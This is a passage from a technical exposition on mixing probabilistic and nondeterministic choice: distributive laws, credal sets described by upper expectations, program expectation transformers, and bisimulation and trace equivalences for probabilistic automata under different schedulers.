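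Without merging, there is a distributive law over any monad in which the order of independent steps doesn't matter and a step whose result isn't used can be left out. Both D and the monad of finite non-empty subsets have these properties, so Fujii and colleagues obtain both Varacca and Winskel's law and the law for multisets from a single theorem. Their construction also doesn't depend on how we write the axioms, whereas deleting an inconvenient equation can have different effects in different presentations of the same theory.

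The theorem also gives a new law that moves indexed valuations past D. An earlier semantics for Markov decision processes, which model an agent whose actions have random effects, relied on swapping two layers of chance, but that swap was not natural. Keeping the histories in one layer separate removes this obstacle, although Fujii and colleagues leave the consequences for decision processes to future work.

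### The equations each repair gives up

The table compares the two repairs with convex sets. "Yes" means that the equation holds for all x, y, z and w, with p strictly between 0 and 1.

| | Sets of indexed valuations | Distributions over multisets | Convex sets of distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| x +_p x = x | no | yes | yes |
| x ⊕ x = x | yes | no | yes |
| x +_p (y ⊕ z) = (x +_p y) ⊕ (x +_p z) | yes | no | yes |
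| x ⊕ (y +_p z) = (x ⊕ y) +_p (x ⊕ z) | no | yes | no |
| (x ⊕ y) +_p (z ⊕ w) = (x +_p z) ⊕ (y +_p w) | no | no | no |
| Law between the two monads | full | full | weak |

Convex sets satisfy both idempotence equations, but they must then also satisfy the convexity law. Indexed valuations avoid it because they drop x +_p x = x, which the law's derivation uses.

The fourth equation is natural for collections. Adding a random record, either y or z, to a database that contains x gives x and y or x and z, with the same probabilities. For unknown choices, the equation would let the scheduler see the result of a coin flip before choosing. Liell-Cock and Staton, who compare the three approaches in much the same form, say that indexed valuations satisfy this equation instead of the third. But Varacca and Winskel's axioms include the third, and the fourth fails in their model because x ⊕ (y +_½ z)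 offers two options, while (x ⊕ y) +_½ (x ⊕ z) offers four.

All three constructions drop the fifth equation, which would let us exchange an unknown choice with an independent coin toss. Liell-Cock and Staton point out that a theory with all five equations, plus x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x and x +_½ y = y +_½ x, would make ⊕ and +_½ the same operation.

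## Describing a set of distributions by its upper expectations

A list of corners describes a convex set completely, but sequencing several steps produces many candidate corners, which software has to prune. A function can also describe the set completely, without listing corners. It takes any numerical quantity and returns that quantity's largest expected value over the set.

Let X be a finite set of outcomes, and let f assign a number to each outcome. We can think of f as a payoff, though it may equally be a cost or a waiting time. Under a distribution p, its expected value is p·f, the sum of p(x)·f(x) over all outcomes x. For a non-empty credal set K, define

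```
upper expectation   E(f) = the largest value of p·f over all p in K
lower expectation   L(f) = the smallest value of p·f over all p in K
```

If f is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, E(f) and L(f) are the event's greatest and smallest probabilities. E and L determine each other, because L(f) = −E(−f).

In the Ellsberg urn, red has probability 1/3, and green and blue share the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. The expected payoff is largest when all of that 2/3 belongs to whichever colour pays more:

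```
E(f) = f(red)/3 + (2/3) · max(f(green), f(blue))
L(f) = f(red)/3 + (2/3) · min(f(green), f(blue))
```

For Ellsberg's $100 bets, this gives

| Bet | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| green | $0 | $66.67 |
| red or blue | $33.33 | $100 |
| green or blue | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Someone who ranks bets by their lower expectation prefers red to green, and "green or blue" to "red or blue". People commonly make these two choices, and no single distribution can explain both.

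### The conditions on an upper expectation

Every upper expectation satisfies four conditions:

```
monotone                 if f ≤ g at every outcome, then E(f) ≤ E(g)
positively homogeneous   E(c·f) = c·E(f)  for every number c ≥ 0
subadditive              E(f + g) ≤ E(f) + E(g)
additive on constants    E(f + c) = E(f) + c  for every number c
```

The third condition is an equation for a single distribution but only an inequality for a credal set, because the distribution that gives f its highest expectation may not do the same for g. A bet on green and a bet on blue each have an upper expectation of $66.67. Together they also have an upper expectation of $66.67, not the sum of $133.33, because the urn cannot contain both 60 green balls and 60 blue ones. Lower expectations satisfy the reverse inequality, L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

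De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur (2008), in *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour*, list seven properties of an upper expectation E and note that three of them imply the rest: subadditivity, homogeneity, and E(f) lying between the smallest and largest values of f. For example, monotonicity follows because if f ≤ g, the bound on E gives E(f − g) ≤ 0, so by subadditivity E(f) ≤ E(g) + E(f − g) ≤ E(g).

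### Recovering the set

Any function E that satisfies the four conditions is the upper expectation of exactly one credal set:

```
K = { p : p·f ≤ E(f) for every f }
```

Each payoff f thus gives a test that a distribution passes or fails. For the urn, a payoff of 1 on red gives p(red) ≤ 1/3, and a payoff of −1 on red gives −p(red) ≤ −1/3. Together these imply p(red) = 1/3, and every distribution that satisfies this passes all the other tests.

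The proof uses the fact that if C is a non-empty closed convex set and q is a point outside it, then some vector w satisfies w·c < w·q for every c in C. To find w, let c* be the point of C closest to q, and take w = q − c*. If some c in C had w·c > w·c*, then a point slightly along the segment from c* towards c would be in C and closer to q than c* is, contradicting the choice of c*. So w·c ≤ w·c* for every c in C, and w·q exceeds w·c* by the squared length of w. The points v with w·v halfway between w·c* and w·q form a hyperplane that separates C from q.

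Suppose first that we know K and have computed E from it. Every member of K passes all the tests, by the definition of E. If q is outside K, the separating vector w is a payoff, and q fails its test because w·q is greater than E(w). The distributions that pass every test are therefore exactly the members of K, so two different credal sets cannot have the same upper expectation. For example, the distribution (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) over red, green and blue is not in the urn's segment. The closest point of the segment is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so w is proportional to (2, −1, −1). That payoff has an upper expectation of 0 for the urn but an expected value of 0.2 under (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

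Now suppose that we know only a function E satisfying the four conditions, and define K by the tests. No member of K gives f an expected value above E(f), so it remains to show that K reaches E(f). Subtracting a constant from f lets us assume that E(f) = 0. Let N be the set of payoffs g with E(g) ≤ 0. It is convex, by subadditivity and homogeneity. It is also closed, because monotonicity and additivity on constants prevent E from changing by more than the largest change in the payoff. For any ε > 0, the payoff f + ε lies outside N, so some w satisfies w·g < w·(f + ε) for every g in N. We can turn w into a member of K:

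1. If g is in N, so is every positive multiple of g. Hence w·g ≤ 0, since otherwise a large multiple would break the inequality. The zero payoff is also in N, so w·(f + ε) > 0.
2. The payoff that is −1 at x and 0 elsewhere is in N, by monotonicity. Hence w(x) ≥ 0 for every x, and dividing w by the sum of its entries gives a probability distribution p.
3. For any payoff g, the payoff g − E(g) is in N, by additivity on constants. Hence p·g ≤ E(g), so p passes every test and belongs to K.
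4. By step 1, p·f > −ε.

K therefore contains distributions under which the expected value of f is as close to 0 as we like. Since K is closed, it also contains one under which the expected value is exactly 0, which completes the proof.

Researchers in imprecise probability call this result, when stated for lower expectations, the lower envelope theorem. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) attributes it to the Hahn–Banach theorem or, in finite dimensions, to Minkowski's separating hyperplane theorem.

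Škulj (2025) points out in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* that the definition of E also makes sense for sets that are not convex. But the expected value of a mixture is never higher than the highest expected value among the distributions in it, so a set and its convex closure have the same upper expectation.

If U and V have upper expectations E_U and E_V, and f is a payoff that assigns a number to each outcome, then the upper expectation of f is max(E_U(f), E_V(f)) under U ⊕ V and p·E_U(f) + (1−p)·E_V(f) under U +_p V. Two expressions therefore denote the same convex set exactly when they have the same value for every payoff, with ⊕ read as a maximum and +_p as a weighted average. A proposed equation is false if its two sides differ for one payoff.

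### Why bounds on events are not enough

For a single distribution, the probabilities of events determine every expected value. This is not true of credal sets, as two sets drawn by Liell-Cock and Staton illustrate. The first is the segment from r (certain red) to ½g + ½b (green or blue with equal probability). The second is the quadrilateral with corners r, ½r + ½g, ½r + ½b and ½g + ½b. Both arise from short programs, and their expressions and upper expectations are

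```
segment         r ⊕ (g +_½ b)          max( f(r), ½f(g) + ½f(b) )
quadrilateral   (r ⊕ g) +_½ (r ⊕ b)    ½·max(f(r), f(g)) + ½·max(f(r), f(b))
```

In both sets, red can have any probability from 0 to 1, and green and blue can each have any probability from 0 to ½. The other events, such as "red or green", are complements of these, so their bounds agree as well.

A bet that pays 0 on red, 10 on green and −10 on blue has an expected payoff of exactly 0 everywhere on the segment, because green and blue are equally likely there. In the quadrilateral, its expected payoff ranges from −5 at the corner ½r + ½b to 5 at the corner ½r + ½g.

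The quadrilateral contains every distribution in which neither green nor blue has a probability above ½. An engineer who computes the segment but records only the bounds on events must therefore allow for the whole quadrilateral, and can no longer show that the bet is fair on average. *Characterizing the Set of Coherent Lower Previsions* (2012) credits the statistician Peter Walley with the general point that bounds on events are less expressive than bounds on expected values.

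### Sequencing becomes nesting

Running two steps in C involves picking a distribution d from the first step's set S, picking a distribution e_x from the second step's set for each state x, and averaging. For a payoff h on the final states, the upper expectation is the largest possible value of

```
Σ_x d(x) · (e_x·h)
```

The weights d(x) are never negative, and the pick at one state does not restrict the picks at others. For any d, the sum is therefore largest when every e_x·h is as large as possible. That largest value is E_x(h), where E_x is the second step's upper expectation from state x. Only d then remains to be chosen:

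```
E(h) = E_S(h′),   where h′(x) = E_x(h)
```

In words, we apply the second step's upper expectation at each state, then treat the results as a payoff for the first step. *A Recursive Algorithm for Computing Inferences in Imprecise Markov Chains* (2019) uses the same rule under the name "law of iterated upper expectations". Replacing every maximum with a minimum gives the rule for lower expectations.

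Suppose, as before, that the robot's chance of advancing lies between 0.5 and 0.7 on each attempt. To find the greatest probability that it is at position 1 after two moves from position 0, let h be 1 at position 1 and 0 elsewhere. On the second move, a robot at position 0 reaches position 1 with probability at most 0.7, and a robot at position 1 stays there with probability at most 0.5. So h′ is 0.7 at position 0 and 0.5 at position 1. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected value of h′ is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.5p, which is largest at p = 0.5 and equals 0.6. This matches the corner (0.15, 0.60, 0.25) of the hexagon, but we did not have to list all eight combinations. The calculation also gives the worst case, in which the chance of advancing is 0.5 on the first attempt, then 0.7 if the robot is still at position 0 and 0.5 if it has advanced.

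The calculation runs backwards because the best option at a state depends only on what can happen afterwards, not on how the system reached that state or how likely it was to do so. A forward calculation must keep every corner, because it is not yet clear which payoff will matter. With m states and k corners for each, it may have to consider kᵐ candidates, whereas the backward calculation compares k numbers at each of the m states. The saving grows with the number of steps, but each new payoff needs a new calculation. De Cooman and colleagues adopt upper expectations because they found that calculating directly with sets runs into computational difficulties.

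Each command in a program now corresponds to a map that turns payoffs on final states into payoffs on initial states. Running commands in sequence means composing these maps, and composition of functions is always associative. For the program that sets X by a fair coin, then to 0, then by an unknown choice, the three maps turn h into the following payoffs, each the same for every initial value of X:

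```
c1:  ½·h(0) + ½·h(1)        c2:  h(0)        c3:  max(h(0), h(1))
```

Whichever pair we combine first, the whole program turns h into max(h(0), h(1)).

Nesting gives the exact answer only if the unknown choices at different states are independent. Škulj calls this "separately specified rows", after the rows of a transition matrix, and describes it as a key computational requirement. The robot's worst case occurs when the chance is 0.7 at position 0 and 0.5 at position 1. A single unknown chance can't equal both, so the hexagon's bounds were too loose when both positions shared one chance.

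### From betting prices to program semantics

The idea developed separately in statistics and computer science. Bruno de Finetti based probability on previsions, which are a person's fair prices for gambles. In a 1991 book, Walley allowed two prices for each gamble: a lower prevision, the highest price the person would pay for it, and an upper prevision, the lowest price they would sell it for. For the $100 bet on green, these could be $0 and $66.67. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) calls a model precise when the two prices coincide. It also states the lower envelope theorem, by which a person's buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the smallest expected values over some set of linear previsions. On a finite set, linear previsions are ordinary distributions.

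Computer scientists started from Edsger Dijkstra's weakest preconditions, which work backwards from a desired property of the final state to the initial states that guarantee it. In the 1980s, Dexter Kozen replaced true-or-false properties with numerical functions to handle programs with random choice. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan extended this to programs that also contain nondeterministic choice. They called the numerical functions "expectations". An expectation in this sense is what we have called a payoff, and *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs* (2020) warns that it is not an expected value. An expectation transformer is a command's backward map. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (2023) defines a demonic transformer, which computes the smallest expected outcome, and an angelic one, which computes the largest. The two agree if the program contains no nondeterministic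 choice.

Additivity on constants weakens when programs may fail to terminate, because adding 1 to the payoff on termination raises the expected payoff by at most 1. For processes that always terminate, *Healthiness from Duality* (2016) proves that a map between payoffs with values from 0 to 1 comes from demonic choice followed by chance if and only if it satisfies a version of the conditions with equality for constants. The conditions also extend to programs with several objectives, such as cost and waiting time, for which *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) uses a transformer that is monotone, positively homogeneous and sublinear.

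In *Mixed Powerdomains for Probability and Nondeterminism*, Keimel and Plotkin (2016) prove representation theorems for three versions of the convex-set construction. They work with domains, ordered spaces in which a loop's meaning is the limit of increasing approximations. Payoffs range from 0 to infinity, and every functional F must be positively homogeneous and preserve increasing limits.

| Version | Value of F(f) | Further conditions |
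|---|---|---|
| lower, or angelic | largest expected value | F(f + g) ≤ F(f) + F(g), and F(1) ≤ 1 |
| upper, or demonic | smallest expected value | F(f + g) ≥ F(f) + F(g), and F(f + 1) ≤ F(f) + 1 |
| order-convex, or erratic | interval from smallest to largest | both inequalities for sums, F(1) ≤ 1 for the larger value, and mediality |

Confusingly, the "lower" version gives upper expectations and the "upper" version gives lower ones. For stopping, the lower version satisfies the bottom axiom, the upper version satisfies the top axiom, and the order-convex version satisfies neither.

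Mediality is the requirement that

```
L(f + g) ≤ L(f) + E(g) ≤ E(f + g)
```

On a finite set with positive and negative payoffs, mediality adds nothing, because L(f) = −E(−f) already ties the two functions together. Without negative payoffs, that formula is unavailable, and L and E can each be correct on their own but incompatible. Suppose that with outcomes x and y, L(f) is the average of f(x) and f(y), and E(f) is the larger of the two. Then E allows x to have probability 1, which is impossible if y has probability at least ½, as L requires. If f pays 1 only on x and g pays 1 only on y, L(f) + E(g) is 1½ but E(f + g) is 1, so mediality fails.

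From these results, Keimel and Plotkin derive an equivalence between two ways of giving a program its meaning. The forward way maps each state to a convex set of distributions, and the backward way maps payoffs to payoffs. Forward maps correspond one-to-one with the backward maps that satisfy the relevant conditions.

Goubault-Larrecq (2024) proves similar theorems for topological spaces in *Isomorphism Theorems between Models of Mixed Choice (Revised)*. In that paper, a prevision is any functional that is positively homogeneous and preserves increasing limits, whether or not it satisfies an inequality for sums. A fork is a pair of lower and upper expectations that together satisfy mediality, which Goubault-Larrecq calls Walley's condition.

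The weak distributive laws for continuous spaces also rely on converting a set of distributions to its functional and back. In *Distributing Retractions, Weak Distributive Laws and Applications to Monads of Hyperspaces*, Goubault-Larrecq (2025) shows that round trips of this kind that satisfy six equations correspond one to one to weak distributive laws. The law is a full distributive law exactly when the round trip changes nothing. For Radon probability measures on compact Hausdorff spaces, the combined monad obtained this way is the monad of forks with total probability 1.

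Some previsions satisfy neither inequality for sums. Suppose an opponent either picks c or lets an ally choose between a and b. The game's value is

```
F(f) = min( max(f(a), f(b)), f(c) )
```

A payoff of 1 on a alone has value 0, and so does a payoff of 1 on c alone, but their sum has value 1, so F is not subadditive. It is not superadditive either, since paying 1 on a and c has value 1, as does paying 1 on b and c, but the sum of these payoffs has value 1 instead of at least 2. Goubault-Larrecq (2026) proves in *Just Previsions* that every prevision is an infimum (greatest lower bound) of sublinear ones. We can read this infimum as a game in which an opponent moves first, and each move gives an ally a set of distributions to choose from.

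### What changes on infinite spaces

With infinitely many outcomes, the four conditions no longer guarantee that a matching set of ordinary distributions exists. For a bounded payoff f on the whole numbers, let E(f) be the limit superior of f, the largest value that f keeps coming arbitrarily close to as n grows. This E satisfies all four conditions. A payoff that is 1 on a single number and 0 elsewhere has E(f) = 0, so any distribution in K would have to give every number probability 0. No ordinary distribution does this, so K is empty.

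One solution is to let K contain more general objects, as Walley's theory does with linear previsions. A linear prevision only has to be linear, give non-negative payoffs non-negative values, and give the constant 1 the value 1, so it can give every single number probability 0. The other solution is to require E to preserve increasing limits. This excludes the limit superior, because the payoffs that are 1 on the numbers up to k and 0 beyond increase to the constant 1 as k grows, but the limit superior gives each of them the value 0 and the constant 1 the value 1.

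Lower expectations can also fail to preserve increasing limits when the choice is infinite, even when every option is an ordinary distribution. If an opponent may pick any whole number, the lower expectation of h is the infimum of its values, which is 0 for each of the payoffs just described and 1 for their limit. Demonic models avoid this by requiring the set of options to be compact, a topological condition that every finite set of options satisfies. Upper expectations preserve increasing limits without that restriction.

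There may also be no largest expected value, so E has to be a least upper bound instead of a maximum. E then cannot distinguish a set from its closure. McIver and Morgan's model therefore uses closed sets, and *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) describes a transition system with uncountably many demonic choices that falls outside the model for this reason. Programs written in McIver and Morgan's own language always produce closed sets. Their original calculus also requires bounded payoffs, so it cannot directly handle the expected value of x + y when the variables x and y have no upper limit. *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs* removes this restriction by allowing infinite values.

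The topological assumptions that the duality needs depend on the kind of choice. For lower expectations, Goubault-Larrecq states an exact correspondence with suitable compact convex sets on every topological space. For upper expectations, the correspondence uses closed convex sets and needs a condition on the space. Locally compact spaces satisfy this condition, as do the Polish spaces used in much of probability theory. Keimel and Plotkin need their spaces to be domains. Their order-convex version also needs the domains to be coherent, which means that the intersection of any two compact upward-closed sets is compact. Earlier work by the Oxford group that pioneered these models covered only countable discrete domains.

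The condition for upper expectations comes partly from a correction. The proof of a lemma in the 2017 version of Goubault-Larrecq's isomorphism paper was wrong, and the revised version proves a slightly less general statement. Goubault-Larrecq checked the later papers that relied on the lemma and found none that the mistake seems to affect.

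## Probabilistic automata, schedulers and when two systems behave alike

Unlike a program that we can judge by the final value of a variable, a communication channel or a controller keeps running, and its users care about the sequence of actions it performs. The standard model of such systems is the probabilistic automaton, which Roberto Segala and Nancy Lynch introduced in 1994. It consists of states, action labels and moves. Each move has a label and leads from a state to a probability distribution over next states. A state may have several moves, even with the same label, and the model assigns no probabilities to the choice among them.

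Stoelinga's *An introduction to probabilistic automata* models a channel that sometimes loses bits. For each bit sent, the channel has two possible moves, one that loses the bit with probability 1/100 and one that loses it with probability 1/200. The two moves can represent ignorance of the true loss rate, or a specification that leaves the rate to whoever builds the channel.

*The Power of Convex Algebras* (Bonchi, Silva and Sokolova, 2017) treats an automaton with state set S as a function that assigns a member of PD(S) to each state and label, with the empty set meaning that no move is available. PD is not a monad, but this causes no problem for a single step, which needs no flattening. The problem arises at the second step, which gives a set of distributions over states that each have their own set of distributions.

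The following automaton continues the earlier example in which "a, then b" had a probability between ½ and 1:

```
x   –a→  x₁            or     x   –a→  x₂ +_½ x₃
x₁  –b→  x +_½ x₃
x₂  –b→  x₃            or     x₂  –c→  x
x₃  has no moves
```

### What a scheduler may use

A path records the states the automaton has visited and the moves it has taken. Formally, a scheduler is a function that maps each finite path to a probability distribution over the moves available in its last state and the option of stopping. A scheduler is deterministic if it always gives one option probability 1, and randomised otherwise. It is memoryless if its choice depends only on the path's last state, and history-dependent if its choice can also depend on the rest of the path.

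To find the probability of a path, we multiply together two numbers from every step: the probability that the scheduler picks the move, and the probability that the move leads to the next state. Suppose the channel loses a 1 and then accepts a second 1, both times using the move with loss rate 1/100. If the scheduler always picks that move, the path has probability 1/100 · 99/100 = 0.0099. Another scheduler picks each of the four sending moves (two bits, two loss rates) with probability 1/4. It picks the required move twice with probability 1/16, so the path has probability 1/16 · 0.0099, or about 0.0006.

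Memory can matter more than randomness. In the automaton above, the sequence a, b, a, c requires different choices on the two visits to x. The first must be the move to x₁, since x₂ leads to a dead end after b. The second must be the fair toss, since x₁ cannot perform c.

| Scheduler | Greatest probability of a, b, a, c |
|---|---|
| memoryless and deterministic | 0 |
| memoryless and randomised | 1/16 |
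| history-dependent | 1/4 |

A memoryless scheduler that picks x₁ with probability q completes the sequence with probability q · ½ · (1−q) · ½, which is largest at q = ½, where it equals 1/16. A history-dependent scheduler can make the right choice both times, so it completes the sequence with probability ½ · ½ = ¼. Letting it also choose at random does not raise this probability. Stoelinga credits Luca de Alfaro with proving that deterministic schedulers suffice for the greatest and smallest probabilities of an event.

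Stoelinga still allows randomised schedulers, since whatever makes the choices may itself be random. If a scheduler picks at random among moves with the same label, the result is a mixture of their distributions, called a combined transition. For the channel, combined transitions give every loss rate between 1/200 and 1/100. They replace each set of distributions with its convex closure. *Revisiting Trace and Testing Equivalences for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Processes* (2014) points out that combined transitions add nothing if no state has two moves with the same label, since a move can then only combine with itself.

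### Matching moves step by step

Someone verifying a large automaton would like to replace it with a smaller one that behaves the same way. The strictest common criterion for this is strong bisimulation. A relation R between states is a strong bisimulation if, whenever R relates s to t, every move of s has a matching move of t with the same label, and vice versa. Two states are strongly bisimilar if some strong bisimulation relates them.

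The moves lead to distributions, so we need to extend R from states to distributions. As in the construction of the weak distributive law, two distributions match if they have a coupling that puts all its probability on pairs related by R. In an example of Stoelinga's, with the states renamed, one move leads to k, m₁ and m₂ with probabilities ½, ⅛ and ⅜. The other leads to k′ and m′ with probability ½ each. If R relates k to k′, and both m₁ and m₂ to m′, this coupling shows that the moves match:

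| | k′ | m′ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | ½ | – | ½ |
| m₁ | – | ⅛ | ⅛ |
| m₂ | – | ⅜ | ⅜ |
| Total | ½ | ½ | 1 |

If R is an equivalence relation on the states, such a coupling exists exactly when both distributions assign the same total probability to each equivalence class.

Convex bisimulation has the same definition, except that a combined transition may match a move. Suppose y can perform b and z cannot do anything, and compare two states:

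```
s  –a→  y        s  –a→  z
t  –a→  y        t  –a→  z        t  –a→  y +_½ z
```

No single move of s matches t's third move, because a coupling of y +_½ z with certain y would have to pair z with y, and a coupling with certain z would have to pair y with z. So s and t are not strongly bisimilar. But s can match the third move by combining its own two moves with equal weights, so s and t are convex bisimilar. If schedulers may randomise, the third move adds no new behaviour, and strong bisimilarity separates two states that behave alike. The difference between s and t is real only if schedulers must choose deterministically. The same distinction between schedulers lies behind indexed valuations and convex sets.

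### Moves between belief states

Both bisimulations compare individual states, so they detect when a random choice happens even if it makes no visible difference. Take two automata that perform a and then b, and end with equal probability in v, which can only perform c, or in w, which can only perform d. The first, Early, tosses its coin during a, and the second, Late, during b:

```
Early  –a→  u₁ +_½ u₂       u₁ –b→ v       u₂ –b→ w
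Late   –a→  u               u  –b→  v +_½ w
```

After a, Early is in u₁ or u₂, and each already determines the outcome. In Late's state u the outcome is not yet determined, so neither u₁ nor u₂ is bisimilar to u.

An observer who cannot see the state has only a probability distribution over states, called a belief state. Bonchi, Silva and Sokolova turn an automaton into a system whose states are belief states. To move from a belief state under label a, we pick a combined transition under a for each state with positive probability, and average the resulting distributions. Early's belief state after a is u₁ +_½ u₂, and Late's is u with certainty. Both then move under b to v +_½ w. The two automata are therefore distribution bisimilar, meaning their initial belief states are bisimilar in the new system.

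The construction resembles determinisation in automata theory, which replaces a nondeterministic automaton with a deterministic one whose states are sets of the original states. A general recipe covers many such constructions, but Bonchi, Silva and Sokolova cannot apply it to probabilistic automata because it requires the missing distributive law between D and P. They instead use a version of the powerset construction for sets that carry an operation +_p. This version produces the expected system on belief states, although it isn't the extension of P that the recipe requires.

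Even a small automaton has infinitely many belief states. To keep proofs finite, Bonchi, Silva and Sokolova let a matching of belief states extend to mixtures, so if d matches d′ and e matches e′, then d +_p e matches d′ +_p e′ without a separate check. They prove that whenever two belief states are equivalent, a finite list of pairs is enough to show it.

In this version, a belief state can perform an action only if every state with positive probability can, which ignores partial success. Suppose that after a, one automaton can perform b with probability ½ and another with probability ¼. Neither belief state can perform b as a whole, so the two automata count as equivalent. In their 2018 work on traces, Bonchi and colleagues avoid this by keeping the part of the belief state that can perform the action and sending the rest to ★, the symbol for stopping.

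### The greatest and smallest probability of a trace

A trace is a sequence of visible labels, such as a, b, a, c. To compute its probabilities in the trace semantics of Bonchi and colleagues, we write the current situation as an expression and replace each state in it with the result of the next label. A state that cannot perform the label becomes ★. Starting from x, this gives

```
x   –a→   x₁ ⊕ (x₂ +_½ x₃)
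    –b→   (x +_½ x₃) ⊕ (x₃ +_½ ★)
    –a→   ((x₁ ⊕ (x₂ +_½ x₃)) +_½ ★) ⊕ ★
    –c→   ((★ ⊕ (x +_½ ★)) +_½ ★) ⊕ ★
```

Every label leads to exactly one expression, so the new system is deterministic. We compute a probability by counting each state as 1 and ★ as 0, and treating +_p as a weighted average. ⊕ is a maximum in may semantics and a minimum in must semantics, while may-must semantics keeps the interval between the two.

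After a and b, the three answers are 1, ½ and [½, 1], consistent with the earlier bounds. After all four labels, the greatest probability is ¼, which earlier required a scheduler with memory to reach. The calculation allows for memory because it inserts all of x's options each time x occurs.

Bonchi and colleagues compare x with a second automaton:

```
y   –a→  y₁    or    y  –a→  y₂ +_½ y₄    or    y  –a→  (y₂ +_½ y₄) +_½ y₃
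y₁  –b→  y +_½ y₄         y₂  –b→  y₄         y₃  –c→  y
y₄  has no moves
```

| Trace | Interval from x | Interval from y |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | [½, 1] | [¼, 1] |
| a, c | [0, ½] | [0, ½] |
| a, b, a, c | [0, ¼] | [0, ¼] |

The third a-move of y reaches y₂ with a probability of only ¼, which lowers the minimum probability of the trace "a, b". x and y have the same maximum probability for every trace, including those not in the table. An engineer may therefore replace x with y to show that a forbidden trace is unlikely, but not to show that a required trace is likely.

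Both automata contain loops, so checking all traces directly would never end. Bonchi and colleagues need only four pairs of expressions, because they can combine matched pairs with ⊕ and +_p without further checks. For example, they match x₃ +_½ x₂ with the last two options of y. After b, the first expression is in a live state with probability ½, and the second offers a choice between probabilities ½ and ¼. When comparing greatest probabilities, the bottom axiom makes the ¼ option redundant.

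Strong bisimilarity implies convex bisimilarity, which implies all three trace equivalences. Bonchi and colleagues also prove that the intervals equal the bounds over schedulers if a tester supplies the labels and the scheduler chooses only among moves with the same label. Segala's schedulers may stop at any time, so under them the smallest probability of every non-empty trace would be 0.

### All traces at once

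A scheduler gives every trace a probability, and these probabilities form a trace distribution. Two automata are trace distribution equivalent if, for every scheduler of either one, the other has a scheduler that gives every trace the same probability. *Distribution-based Bisimulation and Bisimulation Metric in Probabilistic Automata* (2015) also defines an "a priori" version that lets the second scheduler depend on the trace, and finds that this version treats strictly more pairs of automata as equivalent.

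An example shows what the weaker version loses. Let y perform b, let z perform c, and let o have no moves:

```
s  –a→  y +_½ z
t  –a→  y +_½ o        t  –a→  z +_½ o
```

In both automata, the traces "a, b" and "a, c" each have a greatest probability of ½. But s can achieve both probabilities under a single scheduler, whereas in t the two never add up to more than ½. If we relabel c as b, s can perform "a, b" with probability 1, and t with probability at most ½. Relabelling therefore doesn't preserve may trace equivalence, which also considers one trace at a time.

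In *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Automata*, Stoelinga and Vaandrager prove that two automata with finitely many moves for each state and label are trace distribution equivalent exactly when no finite test can distinguish them. These tests run each automaton on its own, and more differences become visible when it runs alongside another component.

### Components that run side by side

A state of the parallel composition A ∥ B is a pair of states, one for each component. If the components share a label, they must perform it together, and each draws its next state independently. On any other label, one component moves while the other stays put. The order of separate moves is nondeterministic because the components' relative speeds are unknown.

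If two components are equivalent, replacing one with the other should leave the behaviour of the whole system unchanged. Trace distribution equivalence does not guarantee this. Stoelinga's counterexample, which adapts an earlier one by Segala, concerns inclusion of trace distributions, and a small change turns it into one about equality. Let N and N⁺ be the following automata, neither of which tosses coins:

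```
N    branch 1:  a, then d or e, then f
     branch 2:  a, then d or e, then g

N⁺   branches 1 and 2, and also
     branch 3:  a, then either d followed by f, or e followed by g
```

In N, the choice between f and g as the last action is made during action a. In branch 3 of N⁺, the last action can depend on whether d or e came before it.

On their own, N and N⁺ have the same trace distributions. Suppose a scheduler takes branch 3 and then picks d with probability p and e otherwise. A scheduler for N gets the same result by taking branch 1 with probability p and then picking d, or else taking branch 2 and then picking e. (Similar mixtures work for schedulers that stop early.)

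Now add a component B that performs a, tosses a fair coin, and permits only d or only e depending on the result. The coin, not the scheduler, now decides between d and e:

| Run | Branch 1 with B | Branch 2 with B | Branch 3 with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, d, f | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| a, e, f | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| a, d, g | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| a, e, g | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Suppose an accident happens if f follows d or g follows e. Its probability is 1 if N⁺ takes branch 3. In N it is at most ½, because branches 1 and 2 each give ½ and so does any mixture of them. The scheduler for N has to choose a branch before the toss, like the person who guesses a coin without seeing it. A verifier who replaces N⁺ with the "equivalent" N would therefore compute an upper bound of ½ for an accident whose probability can be 1. Stoelinga remarks that a random environment can thus distinguish automata that contain no random choices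 themselves.

### Finer equivalences

Segala remedied this by using the weakest relation that implies inclusion of trace distributions and is preserved by parallel composition. Its definition refers to every possible environment, but Segala showed that it is enough to consider one small automaton, which makes a fair choice between two new actions, "left" and "right". The trace distributions of N and N⁺ differ when each runs in parallel with this automaton.

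*Observing Branching Structure Through Probabilistic Contexts* (Lynch, Segala and Vaandrager, 2007) proved that this relation is simulation, the one-way version of bisimulation. Every move of the first automaton must have a match in the second, but the second may have unmatched moves. Couplings again compare the distributions. In another of Stoelinga's examples, one move leads to t with probability ⅓ and u with probability ⅔, and the other to t′ and u′ with probability ½ each. If t′ can simulate both t and u, but u′ can simulate only u, the coupling puts ⅓ on (t, t′), 1/6 on (u, t′) and ½ on (u, u′).

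To prove the result, Lynch and colleagues run the automaton alongside a tester that may output the automaton's current state, with a scheduler that keeps these outputs correct. Another automaton can produce the same outputs only if it can follow the first one state by state. So no coarser relation is safe in every environment if the scheduler has complete information.

The drawback is that simulation reveals internal structure. Lynch (2025), in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, says that a notion of behaviour that survives composition must expose "too much" of an automaton's branching. For example, if schedulers may not stop early, Early and Late both have just one trace distribution, with probability ½ each for "a, b, c" and "a, b, d". Yet Late cannot simulate Early, because Late's state u does not yet determine the outcome. In practical verification, relations this fine often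 allow only small reductions in a component's size.

### Schedulers with less information

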